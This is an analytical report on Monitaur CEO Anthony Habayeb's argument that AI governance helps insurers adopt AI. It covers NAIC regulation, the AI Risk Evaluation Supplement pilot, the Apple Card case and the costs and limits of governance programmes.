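# Anthony Habayeb's argument that AI governance helps insurers adopt AI

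## Who Habayeb is and what AI governance means for an insurer

Anthony Habayeb, co-founder and chief executive of the Boston software company Monitaur, argues that governing AI helps insurers adopt it. He thinks an insurer will use more AI, and sooner, if it knows who owns each of its AI systems, documents how each one works and can show those records to an outsider.

AI governance is the set of policies, assigned responsibilities, tests and records through which a company controls how it builds, buys and uses AI. People in insurance tend to associate governance with compliance, and so with a cost that regulators impose. Habayeb agrees that compliance is part of governance, but in Monitaur's *Governance as a roadmap for AI transformation in insurance*, an interview from a 2025 trade conference in Las Vegas, he called it "table stakes", meaning the minimum requirement. He said his customers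 come mainly because they are excited about the business opportunity in AI. In Monitaur's *CIO chat*, an interview the company circulated in February 2026, he said governance can be a "business enabler".

### Habayeb and his company

Before he moved into insurance, Habayeb worked as a strategy consultant at Accenture, held executive posts at Yahoo, the newspaper publisher Gannett and the job site Monster, and advised a few AI start-ups. He told the trade magazine Carrier Management for a March 2023 profile that he became "pretty obsessed" around 2016 with what AI might change. In 2019 he founded Monitaur with Andrew Clark, now its chief technology officer, and Michael Herman, its lead engineer. Habayeb (2023) wrote that the prospect of AI changing the fight against cancer inspired him personally, and that the company found the insurance industry along the way. He said in the profile that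 insurance attracted him because its regulation is decentralised and complex, which left room for software that sits between new technology and the people who have to supervise it.

Monitaur sells that software. Its platform keeps a company's policies, test results and decision records for its models in one place. Monitaur describes the purpose as assurance, which means checking that a system and its controls work as claimed and producing evidence of it. In March 2023 the company announced $4.6 million in funding, in a round led by the investment firm Cultivation Capital. In the same announcement, John True, the Cultivation partner who joined Monitaur's board, called governance and assurance "strategic business enablers", so the company has used the language of enabling since at least then. An autumn 2023 press release, Monitaur's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Anthony Habayeb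 Available to Discuss Responsible and Ethical AI*, names Progressive and Unum, two large American carriers (insurers that bear the risk they insure), as customers. Other customers are technology vendors that sell to insurers and have to answer their clients' questions about AI. By September 2026, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), the research firm Gartner had placed Monitaur among the "Visionary" companies in its first ranking of AI governance platforms.

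Habayeb also has close ties to regulators. He is a director of the IRES Foundation, which teaches regulators and companies about state insurance regulation. *Anthony Habayeb*, a short biography from NOLHGA, the national organisation of life and health insurance guaranty associations, says he has frequently contributed on AI risks to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators draft common standards. One of Monitaur's advisers, Evan Daniels, used to run Arizona's insurance regulator and was a co-vice chair of the NAIC committee that deals with AI.

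So Habayeb sells what he recommends. Monitaur gains customers if insurers come to believe that governance speeds up AI adoption, or if regulators ask for more records. In October 2025 he spoke at InsureTech Connect on governance as a "Key Differentiator and Strategic Enabler", and the conference's speaker page, *Anthony Habayeb*, listed the session as presented by Monitaur. This commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from somebody else, though it doesn't mean he is wrong.

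### Where insurers use AI, and how many do

Insurers use AI for most kinds of decisions about customers. In underwriting, models help insurers decide whom to insure and on what terms. In pricing, they estimate how much a customer is likely to cost. Claims departments use models to sort, summarise or pay claims, and fraud teams use them to flag suspicious ones. Health insurers also use them in utilisation management, the review of whether a treatment is necessary.

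The best figures on how many insurers do this come from the NAIC, whose members surveyed four lines of business in turn, using their legal powers to examine companies. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, compared the four surveys by the share of responding companies that use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it.

| Line of insurance | Date of the survey | Use, plan to use or plan to explore AI | Does "AI" include simpler statistical models? |
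|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | Data from 2021, published December 2022 | 88% | No |
| Home | 2023 | 70% | No |
| Life | 2023 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | November 2024 to January 2025 | 92% | Yes |

The simpler models in the last column are generalised linear and additive models, statistical formulas that actuaries used long before anyone called them AI. The life and health surveys counted them, but the car and home surveys did not. Life insurers therefore came last even under the broader definition, while health insurers' narrow lead over car insurers may be partly due to the wording and the three years between the surveys.

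The figures also lean towards large companies. The car survey covered nine states and insurers with at least $75 million in premiums, according to the software vendor SAS. Hilton (2023) reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *58% of Life Insurers Use Artificial Intelligence or Are Interested* that the life survey covered 161 companies, each with at least $250 million in national life premiums, and that they used AI mainly for marketing and underwriting. These figures don't show how small regional carriers use AI. Counting companies that "plan to explore" AI also sets a low bar. The health figure is firmer, as the NAIC (2025) reported that 84% of the 93 health insurers in its survey were already using AI in some capacity.

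Companies use AI more for some kinds of work than for others. Humphreys's memo gives a percentage "in production" for each of ten areas of a health insurer's work, though it is unclear what the percentages are of. The highest is 79%, for strategic operations. Fraud detection is at 70% and deciding claims at 62%. The lowest is 29%, for prior authorisation, where the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it. For individual health plans, 52 companies listed approving such requests as a use of AI, and nine listed denying them. No company had a model in production that calculated the factors behind its premiums. Insurers seem to use AI most where mistakes are easiest to correct, although fraud detection doesn't fit that pattern well.

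Newer kinds of AI have so far followed a similar path. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told an NAIC working group what he was hearing from companies. He said that AI in underwriting mostly turns unstructured documents into structured data, and that in claims it helps adjusters with summaries, according to the minutes (NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, 2026). Agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself, remained mostly in early pilots, partly because companies were wary of operational and regulatory trouble. Habayeb says governance can relieve that wariness.

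### One model, from proposal to monitoring

A hypothetical home insurer illustrates how a governance programme applies to a single AI system. The insurer wants to pay simple water-damage claims faster, so its claims department proposes a model that scores each new claim from 0 to 100 by how safely the company can pay it without sending an adjuster. Claims above 80 would go straight to payment, and a person would review the rest.

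The department first writes down what the score is for and which data the model will use (photographs, repair estimates and the customer's past claims). It also writes down that the model may not refuse a claim. Habayeb thinks every project should start this way. In the Carrier Management profile, he said a company should be "crystal clear" about its use case, the benefits it expects and the data it hands over.

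The company then adds the proposal to its AI inventory, the list it keeps of every AI system it uses, with each system's purpose, owner and level of risk. The entry notes that the part of the model that reads photographs comes from a vendor, and it lists the vice-president for property claims as the owner. She did not build the model and may not know how to, but she is accountable for how it affects customers and can switch it off.

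The company then rates the model's risk. The NAIC's Model Bulletin on AI lists five things to weigh: the nature of the decision, the harm a wrong one could do, how much people are involved in it, how well the company can explain the outcome to the customer, and how much the company relies on outside suppliers. Here, a score that is too low makes a family with a flooded kitchen wait another week, while one that is too high costs the insurer money. Nobody loses a valid claim outright, so the company rates the model as medium risk. If the model could refuse claims, the company would rate it as high risk and test it more heavily.

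A team that did not build the model now runs it on 5,000 old claims that were not used to build it, and compares its scores with what adjusters decided at the time. The team also checks whether the model errs more often for some groups of customers than for others. An insurer without data on its customers' race has to infer it for this check, and the health insurers in Humphreys's memo most often did so from names and addresses. If, for example, the test shows that customers in older neighbourhoods wait longer than the adjusters' decisions would justify, because the model rates claims as more suspicious when the photographs show old pipes, the builders correct the model and the team tests it again.

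A committee from the claims, compliance, legal and actuarial departments reads the results and approves this version of the model for a year, on condition that adjusters recheck one in every fifty claims it pays. The committee's minutes record what each member agreed to.

Once the model goes live, the company monitors it. Models become less accurate as conditions diverge from their training data, which the Model Bulletin calls model drift. Here, repair prices jump after a hard winter, and the model, trained on last year's prices, begins to approve inflated estimates. The company had decided in advance that if adjusters disagreed with more than 5% of the payments they re-examined, it would raise the threshold for automatic payment from 80 to 90 and bring back the testers. In March the figure reaches 7%, and the company raises the threshold. Imsirovic told the working group to look for this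 kind of consequence, since "a dashboard that never changes anything is weak evidence". If the vendor updates its photograph reader, the insurer also needs to be told and to test the model again, and it can count on both only if the contract provides for them.

Two years later, a customer complains that she waited nine days for a payment her neighbour received in one. An examiner who has never seen the model can look up which version scored her claim, what the score was, how that version performed in testing and who approved it. This is an example of auditability, which means that someone who did not build a system can check its design, data, tests and decisions afterwards.

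All of this work takes time, and it very probably delays the launch of a company's first model. For Habayeb to be right, it has to save at least as much time elsewhere. It might do so on the next model, which can reuse the inventory, the committee and the tests, or by sparing a nervous company months of deciding whether to launch at all.

### State regulation and the Model Bulletin

An American insurer answers mainly to the states in which it does business. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* that the McCarran-Ferguson framework in federal law reserves insurance regulation to the states. Each state has its own insurance department and statutes, so a carrier that sells in forty states deals with forty departments. The departments inspect insurers mainly through market conduct exams, which look at how a company treats its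 customers, and financial exams, which look at whether it can pay its claims.

The NAIC brings together the chief insurance regulators of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories. It can draft rules but cannot impose them. The Model Bulletin, which the NAIC (2023) adopted on December 4 of that year, is therefore a template with blanks for a state's name and the numbers of its laws, and it takes effect in a state when that state adopts it. The NAIC (2023) said in its press release that the bulletin is "not a model law or regulation". It relies on existing statutes, such as those against unfair trade practices, unfair claims handling and unfairly discriminatory rates, which apply whether an employee or an algorithm makes the decision.

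Under the bulletin, every insurer should keep a written programme for the AI that makes or supports regulated decisions. Senior managers who answer to the board should run it. It should cover each system from design to retirement, whether the insurer built or bought it. It should also include most of what the invented company did above: an inventory of predictive models, documentation, validation and checks for drift. The insurer should tell customers that AI is in use. Before relying on a vendor, it should do its own checks and, "where appropriate and available", write into the contract a right to audit and a duty to cooperate with regulators.

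The bulletin deliberately leaves much of this open. Controls should match the risk to consumers, but the insurer assesses that risk itself, and the bulletin sets no pass mark for accuracy or bias. It is firmer about inspection: an insurer under investigation can expect questions about its AI and requests for the documents behind it, whether or not it has a written programme. Twelve states spent much of 2026 trying out a common list of such questions, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) noted that the list had until recently been called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool.

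By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to the NAIC (2026). The NAIC lists California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately because they have their own insurance rules or guidance. In a May 2025 release, it gave a figure of "nearly 30 states", which probably included those four. Puerto Rico followed with a ruling letter on June 11, 2026, which RegEd's *Insurance Regulatory Roundup* (2026) describes as aligned with the bulletin. The other 22 states are not on the NAIC's list, though their ordinary insurance law still applies to decisions made by algorithms.

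So a carrier that sells nationally needs a governance programme even if it is in no hurry to adopt AI, and most large carriers say they have at least started one. In the NAIC's health survey, nearly 92% of companies reported governance principles modelled on the NAIC's own. Fewer reported the work that should follow from those principles, with 59 companies saying they audit their AI models and 25 saying they do not. Because large insurers with no AI governance are becoming rare, a fair test of Habayeb's claim has to compare insurers by how well they govern AI.

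## Habayeb's argument, step by step

Habayeb starts from the idea that insurers hold back on AI because they can't see well enough what it is doing. In a March 2023 profile in Carrier Management, he said the industry lacked "visibility and confidence" about what happens inside its models. If a lack of confidence limits adoption, then whatever gives people confidence should increase adoption. He made the point most simply in *Responsible AI*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The AI Fundamentalists, where he was a guest of Andrew Clark and Mangalik. He said governance had struck him as a boring thing to build, but with it "maybe we'll actually use this technology in places that it really matters". The interview was friendly, as Clark is his co-founder.

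Executives need that confidence to approve a project, managers to choose between projects, and regulators to accept the result. Customers need it because the result affects them. Habayeb has an argument for each group, though he made these arguments in different places over about five years.

### Getting a project approved

An executive who approves a claims model takes responsibility for something she probably can't inspect. If nobody can tell her who owns the model, what it is for or how it did in testing, the safe choice is to reject it. Habayeb thinks this is why some companies refuse to use AI at all. On the podcast he said he hated hearing that a company had banned large language models outright, because it meant nobody had taken the time to work out rules for using them. Show notes for his appearance on The Insurtech Leadership Podcast say more broadly that large companies' oversight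 of AI is too weak for them to have confidence in it.

The people who build models also need rules. Habayeb told Clark and Mangalik that it must be hard to build AI in a company with endless opportunities and no guidelines. When builders know the limits, they can go ahead with work that falls within them.

Monitaur reports that this happened at one of its customers. According to its marketing case study, *Building trust and transparency in 90 days with AI governance in insurance*, the customer put its AI projects into one central record and got "greater AI adoption" and more confidence among its top executives. We can't know from a vendor's account of one customer what that customer would have done without the software.

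The reasoning also has a gap, because an executive who sees more of a model may find reasons to turn it down, such as more mistakes with older customers. Visibility leads to more approvals only if most models look better on inspection than executives had feared. That may well be true of models that summarise documents, but it is less obvious for models that help decide who gets cover.

### Choosing and measuring projects

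In the interview for chief information officers that Monitaur circulated in February 2026, Habayeb said that better structure helps a company prioritise its AI projects, agree on them and measure whether they work. He called this "really obvious and intuitive".

In the podcast, Habayeb says he would ask the same plain questions of every project, such as what the company is about to build, how much money it needs and whom it could hurt. People with no technical training can answer them. His advice for a chatbot that helps staff find internal documents is "Have fun", but he thinks a company should be more serious about a project that diagnoses diabetes. Sorting projects this way saves time because harmless ones go through quickly, whereas a nervous company without a way to sort them may treat every project as dangerous. Writing down the expected benefit at the start also lets managers compare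 it with the results later.

Habayeb thinks some forms of governance are ineffective. He described committees of well-meaning people who have opinions but no framework, and who never turn their discussions into written rules. If the IT department runs governance alone, it logs and monitors everything without first deciding what would count as a bad outcome. If lawyers and compliance staff run it alone, they write policies too abstract for engineers to carry out. He wants the departments to agree on the rules before putting anything into practice. In the interview for chief information officers, he also said that policies should come before software, even though he sells the software.

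These qualifications are sensible, but they make his claim harder to test. If an insurer with a large governance programme adopts AI slowly, he can reply that the programme was bad. A fair test has to judge a programme's quality by something other than how much AI the company adopts.

### Having the evidence ready for regulators

In 2022, California's insurance department issued a bulletin that reserved its right to examine insurers' algorithms and models. In an Insurance Journal article that August, Habayeb warned that companies without strong policies and documentation would be in "a very awkward position" if the department used that right. According to Monitaur's summary of his interview at the ITC Vegas conference in October 2025, he said regulators were preparing to ask about AI during financial exams and would want a "package of proof".

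An insurer that keeps records as it works doesn't have to reconstruct them under a deadline when examiners ask for them. Monitaur's *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month*, a marketing post from 2026, adds that examiners trust dated approval logs more than documents written for the exam. Keeping such records makes exams easier, but it increases adoption only if fear of regulators was holding the company back, and Habayeb's evidence for that is an anecdote. He told Clark and Mangalik that he had heard the chief risk officer of a huge global company say they weren't scared of the EU's AI Act, because the company already listed, tested and monitored its models. He didn't name the company or say whether it used more AI than its rivals.

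Habayeb also argues that regulation itself can help. In the 2023 profile he called insurance regulations "pro-innovation", as long as companies can meet regulators' expectations and regulators can administer them. On the podcast he said that modellers often know they need an independent tester or better data but can't persuade their managers to pay for it. Once a regulator requires the work, he said, they can get the money.

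Habayeb said regulation would mean extra work and expense, but he compared it to seatbelts and thought it was worth it. He also admitted that regulation is good for Monitaur and that he might seem biased. When they discussed whether regulation hurts innovation, Sid Mangalik, the other host, said "flat out no". Habayeb was milder, saying he didn't think regulation was an "inhibitor" and that he thought it could help "if done correctly".

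Habayeb's argument therefore depends heavily on what regulators ask for. His examples of requirements were testing, knowing where data comes from, choosing a suitable model and monitoring its performance, and he said no good modeller would object to these. Rules that go beyond good practice would add work without improving the models, and he has this concern about some of the NAIC's new questions. Even so, he wrote in Monitaur's spring 2026 post *NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* that he expected a shared set of questions to make exams more predictable.

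### Keeping customers' confidence: the Apple Card

Customers rarely see an insurer's models, but the models' decisions affect them. In Risk & Insurance's *An Eye on AI* (2022), Habayeb said people would like to know that "someone's tested it" when a model decides something about them. He thought people forgive mistakes but not negligence.

His main example of lost confidence comes from banking. Apple launched a credit card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which set each customer's credit limit. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Others reported similar gaps. Habayeb (2021) wrote in *The Need for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a December article for Claims Journal, that neither company could explain how its models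 set the limits, because the systems "were not auditable". He added that they had no plan for answering charges of proxy discrimination, in which a model treats groups differently by using data that stands in for a trait such as sex. He called the result a public relations disaster.

New York's Department of Financial Services had published its findings nine months earlier, and they contradict much of this account. Its investigators analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no unlawful discrimination, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. Goldman had a fair lending programme meant to keep sex and other prohibited traits out of its decisions, and it could list the factors it used, such as income, debts and missed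 payments. The department called the decisions "explainable, lawful, and consistent with the Bank's credit policy", Banking Dive reported.

The department found no unlawful discrimination, and Goldman could explain its decisions to a regulator, but it did much worse at explaining them to customers. The department concluded that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust. Some of the anger arose because people who spend on a spouse's account as an authorised user may wrongly assume that they have the same credit profile as the spouse. Customers who disliked their terms also had to wait six months to appeal, a rule the companies later changed. According to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021), another law firm's summary, the department also warned that the data lenders use can perpetuate "unintended biased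 outcomes" without breaking the law.

The case supports what Habayeb says about regulators better than what he says about customers. Goldman's records helped clear the bank, but that took 16 months, and the damage to its reputation came at the start. An audit trail reassures customers only if someone at the company can quickly use it to give them a plain answer.

Goldman and Apple also got into trouble over how they handled disputed charges. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took action against them in October 2024, for a total of about $89 million. According to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, Goldman's board was warned on August 16, 2019 that the dispute system was "not fully ready". The card launched four days later. The problem was not a credit model, but it bears on Habayeb's argument because the board had the visibility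 he recommends and the launch still went ahead, when good governance would have delayed it.

### How the claim grew between 2021 and 2026

| Date | Where | What governance does, according to Habayeb |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Claims Journal article | Protects insurers and lets them deploy AI "with confidence" |
| March 2023 | Carrier Management profile | Shows companies, regulators and consumers what models do |
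| June 2023 | Carrier Management essay | Can "accelerate" AI's benefits |
| 2024 | The AI Fundamentalists podcast | Gives builders clear limits and helps them get resources |
| October 2025 | ITC Vegas interview | Acts as a "roadmap or enabler" for AI projects |
| Circulated February 2026 | Interview for chief information officers | Helps companies rank and measure projects, and improves returns |

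Much of his advice has stayed the same. He has consistently wanted people from several departments to share the work and companies to be able to show how they built and tested their models. He has always favoured using AI, and in the 2023 profile he saw a bigger risk for insurers that avoid it than for those that use it without enough control.

Habayeb's claims about speed have become stronger. In 2021 he wrote that insurers building with AI could get products to market faster than competitors, but he attributed that speed to AI and said governance provided confidence. In the June 2023 essay, he wrote that he and his partners had founded Monitaur believing that governance could accelerate AI's benefits. By 2025 he was calling compliance "table stakes" and governance the "roadmap".

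In the 2023 essay, Habayeb also argues that insurers' AI governance could help other industries adopt AI. He points out that highways, office buildings and new medical devices all depend on insurance, because few people will pay for a risky project if they have to bear the whole loss themselves. He expects AI to be similar. An insurer that has learned to govern its own AI should be better at judging another company's AI and deciding whether to insure it. A hospital might then buy a diagnostic system it would otherwise consider too risky. The idea is appealing, but it concerns what insurers sell, so it could be right even if governance did nothing to speed up insurers' own use of AI.

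The most practical addition is a single standard for the AI an insurer builds and the AI it buys. Habayeb had said in 2022 that carriers answer for the results of their vendors' algorithms. In the 2025 interview he told them to apply the same corporate policy and risk ratings to vendors as to internal teams, and to make vendors demonstrate their governance in the same way. This matters for adoption because so much AI now arrives inside other products that an insurer governing only its own models, however well, could know little about most of the AI it uses.

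Monitaur sometimes states Habayeb's claims more strongly than he does. In its summary of the ITC Vegas interview, Monitaur wrote that carriers' biggest AI risk "isn't the AI they build" but the AI embedded in what they buy. In the direct quotation Monitaur printed in its December 2025 newsletter, Habayeb said the biggest risk is "not only what you're building", and he attributed to "some data" a forecast that 85 to 90 percent of vendors will have AI in their products by 2027. Similarly, his "business enabler" remark in the interview for chief information officers began "If we can be", but Monitaur's *AI Governance Newsletter* (2026) advertised that interview as being about governance "as an enabler of growth".

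### When a programme would pay for itself

A small calculation shows what the time-saving part of the argument requires. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it is not Habayeb's.

Suppose an insurer spends 12 staff-months setting up a governance programme. Without the programme, its staff would review each new AI system from scratch, at a cost of 3 staff-months. With it, they reuse the same forms and tests and need only 1. Each system then saves 2 staff-months, so the programme pays for itself after

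12 ÷ (3 − 1) = 6 systems.

At that point the insurer has spent 18 staff-months either way. After three systems it is still 6 staff-months behind, and after 20 it is 28 ahead.

The example assumes that the insurer would review its systems even without a programme. If it would launch them unreviewed, the programme saves no review time and has to justify its cost in another way, such as by preventing an expensive failure. The example also assumes that the systems are similar enough to share tests and that the shorter review catches as many problems as the longer one.

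Upkeep also greatly affects how long an insurer takes to recover the original 12 staff-months. Suppose the programme takes 6 staff-months a year to run. An insurer that adds four systems a year saves 8 staff-months on reviews, or 2 after upkeep, so it needs six years to recover the 12. An insurer that adds three systems a year never recovers them, because upkeep uses up the 6 staff-months it saves.

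The arithmetic therefore works out better for large companies. Grant Thornton's *Insurance insights 2026 AI impact survey report* (2026) describes one of the consultancy's clients, which completed reviews of more than 200 AI use cases. At that scale, 12 staff-months is a small amount of work. But the consultancy also redesigned the client's review process to speed it up, which suggests that reviews can become a bottleneck. Staff-months don't measure that delay. A review that takes one month of work and then waits three months for a committee delays the launch by four months.

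### A weak claim and a strong one

Habayeb's statements support a weak claim, that governance need not slow adoption, and a strong one, that more governance speeds it up. His 2024 statement that regulation was no inhibitor is close to the weak claim. His use of the words "accelerate" and "enabler" fits the strong one, as does his remark that companies with more advanced governance get two to three times better returns on AI.

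A few insurers that govern their AI carefully and still adopt it quickly would be enough to establish the weak claim. The strong claim requires evidence that insurers with more governance adopt AI faster than otherwise similar insurers with less, and that governance is the reason. This is difficult to show, because a company with plenty of money and good engineers will probably have more AI and more governance anyway.

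The strong claim must also have limits. Adding ten more approvals wouldn't make a document-search chatbot launch sooner, and Habayeb himself advises leaving such a chatbot mostly alone. The most plausible version is that shared rules save time for an insurer with many AI systems, some of them risky, up to the point where another check takes more time than it saves.

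## The case that governance is a burden or exists only on paper

An insurer may put more work into governance records than they are worth, or it may keep thorough records of a model that still treats customers unfairly. The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, the NAIC's common list of questions, is a good case for examining both concerns because it itemizes what an American regulator may want from an insurer.

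### The four exhibits

The supplement consists of four questionnaires, which regulators call exhibits. As PYMNTS explains, it isn't a certification programme, a rating system or a new law, and the NAIC's working group on AI renamed it to reduce confusion about that. State examiners can use it in a market conduct or financial exam, or on its own. The working group took up the fifth draft on August 31, 2026.

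| Exhibit | Subject | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|---|
| A | Extent of use | Counts of AI systems and models in 13 areas of work, plus a model inventory |
| B | Governance | Its written AI programme, with either a narrative or a checklist |
| C | High-risk models | 15 answers about each model the regulator asks about |
| D | Data | The use and source of up to 25 types of data, for each line of business |

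Exhibit A has eight counts for each area of work, so a company that uses AI in every area could have to supply 104 numbers. It has separate counts for models that directly affect consumers and models with a material effect on the company's finances. It also separates generalised linear models, the older statistical formulas, from generative and agentic AI. A regulator who sees that a company uses only the older kind can decide to stop there.

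In the Exhibit B checklist, the insurer gives the document and page number where its programme deals with each of 16 topics, such as staff training and customer complaints. In the narrative version, it also explains how it finds and corrects errors, and says whether it cut staff when it introduced a system that affects consumers. In Exhibit C, it reports on individual models, stating what each one is for, its limitations, when the company last tested it, and whether any regulator has taken action over it. The data types in Exhibit D range from weather and aerial imagery to criminal convictions, voice analysis and race.

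The company decides by its own criteria which models are high-risk. The hypothetical home insurer that rated its water-damage model as medium risk could therefore leave it out of Exhibit C, unless an examiner noticed it in the inventory and asked about it. The draft limits this discretion in one way, by asking for the company's rating of inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. An insurer therefore can't call a dangerous model safe on the grounds that it watches the model closely.

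### The pilot and the planned vote

The pilot ran from March to September 2026 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Regulators from these states met nearly every week to compare notes. Some added the questions to exams they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire, according to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026). Each state could change the questions or add its own.

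The working group revised the text using comments from the states and a survey of the companies. It planned a sixth draft for October and hoped to adopt a seventh at the NAIC's Fall National Meeting, which *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) listed for November 14–17 in Dallas. It is unclear whether the NAIC adopted the supplement there, or with what changes.

Even if adopted, the exhibits would be optional for states. Monitaur was therefore too confident when it wrote, in an unsigned August post, that a "nationwide rollout" was expected in November. A vote would usefully give every state the same starting text, but each department would still decide when to use it and how much of it to send.

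### Why insurers object

Trade groups heavily criticised the project at the NAIC's December 2025 meeting, before the pilot began, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Ten insurers were due to take part at that point. According to Monitaur, the industry lobbied hard over who is responsible for AI bought from vendors but lost, and the insurer remains responsible. People who commented on earlier drafts also brought up the document's scope, according to the NAIC's list of changes.

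The fifth draft gives insurers several reasons to complain, though it also addresses some of them. One is duplication, since a carrier that sells in forty states could receive the same questions many times. The draft tells a company to say so if it has already given the information to any state, and regulators "may accept" the earlier answer if it is still current. That helps, but a regulator may also refuse, and an answer written for Virginia may not fit a question that Maryland has reworded.

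The questions are also broad. The NAIC was widening the pilot's scope, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*, and the fifth draft counts generalised linear models as machine learning. Insurers therefore now have to list as AI some work that regulators have long known about. The NAIC includes these models because an old formula can discriminate unfairly too. This seems right, but it means that a company that has bought no new AI may have a long form to fill in.

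Confidentiality depends on the state. The draft says regulators will protect the answers under the requesting state's law and should cite the statutes that apply. A carrier that answers twelve departments therefore relies on the protections in each state. The answers could include vendors' names, the weaknesses of a pricing model and past disputes with regulators, all of which would interest a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer.

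The draft also tries to serve two kinds of exam with one document. It borrows its definition of materiality from financial exams, where it means the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's finances would change. This works for a model that sets reserves, the money an insurer holds to pay future claims, but works badly for one that underpays 300 families by $2,000 each. That $600,000 may be trivial for a national carrier, but each family has lost a month's rent. The draft counts consumer effects separately, but a single materiality threshold still appears at the top of Exhibit A. Regulators would do better to use the dollar threshold only for financial risk.

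The amount of work depends on how many models and lines of business a company has. If a regulator sent everything to an insurer with six high-risk models and three lines of business, the insurer would write 90 answers for Exhibit C and go through 75 rows for Exhibit D, though it could leave blank any row for data its models don't use. Regulators don't have to send everything, and the draft includes repeated instructions to cut the exhibits down for narrower exams. During the pilot, however, states often sent companies several parts at once because they were testing the document.

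The burden also depends on what the company already has. An insurer with an AI inventory can submit it in place of Exhibit A, so some of the burden insurers complain about is work they had put off, as we would expect if Habayeb is right. This explanation fits Exhibit D less well, because a company may know exactly how its models perform and still have no reason, apart from the exam, to sort the models' data into the NAIC's 25 categories.

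### Where Habayeb agrees with the critics

Habayeb made a similar complaint about the data exhibit in his spring 2026 post for Monitaur. He expected the exhibit to be challenging because it called for the origin, quality checks and documentation of many kinds of data. He saw a "slippery slope" from examining AI to examining everything a company does with data, and warned of a lot of effort "without clear value or results" for both regulators and companies. His criticism is more credible than his praise because a longer exhibit would probably be good for Monitaur's business.

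The fifth draft may have met part of his concern. Its table for Exhibit D covers how a model uses each type of data and where the data comes from, and has no column for quality checks. Regulators can still ask for a data dictionary, which defines every field in a dataset.

His other doubts were about the regulators. He noted in the same post that one purpose of the pilot was to find out where they needed more training. In 2023 he had set the condition that regulators be able to administer what they expect, and a regulator who collects 104 counts without knowing what to do with them would fail it. He also warned that states could adapt the questions, so compliance might differ slightly from state to state.

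Even so, he thought most of the content was "fundamentally good business". He expects the shared questions to make exams more predictable, but for that they would have to replace the questions states ask now, and so far several states seem to be adding more. The NAIC (2026) said in its plan for the pilot that states remained free to take other action on AI, and at least two of the twelve have done so. In November 2026 California's insurance department began collecting information from insurers about their AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

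Connecticut has gone further. The Connecticut Insurance Department's bulletin *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) already required insurers based there to certify their compliance every year. In early December 2026, the state proposed that insurers also test AI in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis and have a way to halt AI actions that nobody had authorised (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

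The supplement is a list of questions, whereas Connecticut's proposal would require insurers to take specific steps. Habayeb could reasonably welcome both requirements, since he already favours testing and monitoring. But a national carrier would have to meet Connecticut's requirements as well as answer the common questions. If ten other states each wrote their own version, his hope for predictable exams would look weak.

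### Good paperwork and unfair results

A company can answer every question in the supplement truthfully and still treat its customers unfairly. In Exhibit B, it shows that it has policies and where to find them. In Exhibit C, it discusses how it tests for accuracy and unfair discrimination, but no field requires the results. None of the four exhibits requires the share of claims a model got wrong, or a comparison of how long different groups of customers waited to be paid. An examiner can add such questions, but one who sends the standard form may learn very little about the company's decisions, even after learning a lot about its procedures.

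The draft's definition of an "adverse consumer outcome" makes this worse, because it covers only decisions that harm a consumer in a way that violates standards the department enforces. If a model makes customers in poorer neighbourhoods wait longer for legitimate reasons that correlate with income, and no law forbids it, the definition doesn't cover the result. New York's regulator warned of the same gap in the Apple Card case.

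Imsirovic of AM Best told the working group in August 2026 that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice, according to the NAIC's minutes. He also said that "policy alone is not enough". Monitaur later described this as the difference between documentary governance, where a company answers an examiner with policies, and operational governance, where it answers with evidence.

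He wanted four kinds of evidence from a company. It should have an inventory that shows which decisions each system affects and how much the system can do on its own. It should be able to say what it did when monitoring found a problem. It should have an example of a person who challenged or changed a model's result, or stopped the process. Where it relies on a vendor or on agentic AI, it should be able to notice a change, test its effect, and stop the system or return to a safe version.

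Imsirovic also explained how a company with good intentions ends up with governance that exists only on paper. A trial of a tool goes well, and more people start using it. Nobody redesigns the work around the tool or settles who is accountable, and the company only later realises that its process never changed to fit. When the working group's chair asked where companies struggle most, Imsirovic named this failure to redesign how the business operates.

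An approval can also go out of date even if the model does not change. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which advanced models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, improved their performance by 59% without retraining. If an insurer gives an approved claims model more time, better tools or wider permissions, the system may therefore become riskier while its inventory entry stays the same.

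The best reply on Habayeb's side is that some records are much harder to fake than a policy, which anyone can write the week before an exam. A test result has to predate the launch it supposedly justified, and a log of overrides has to match the payments the company made. Forging such records consistently would be fraud and would take more effort than most companies would put in.

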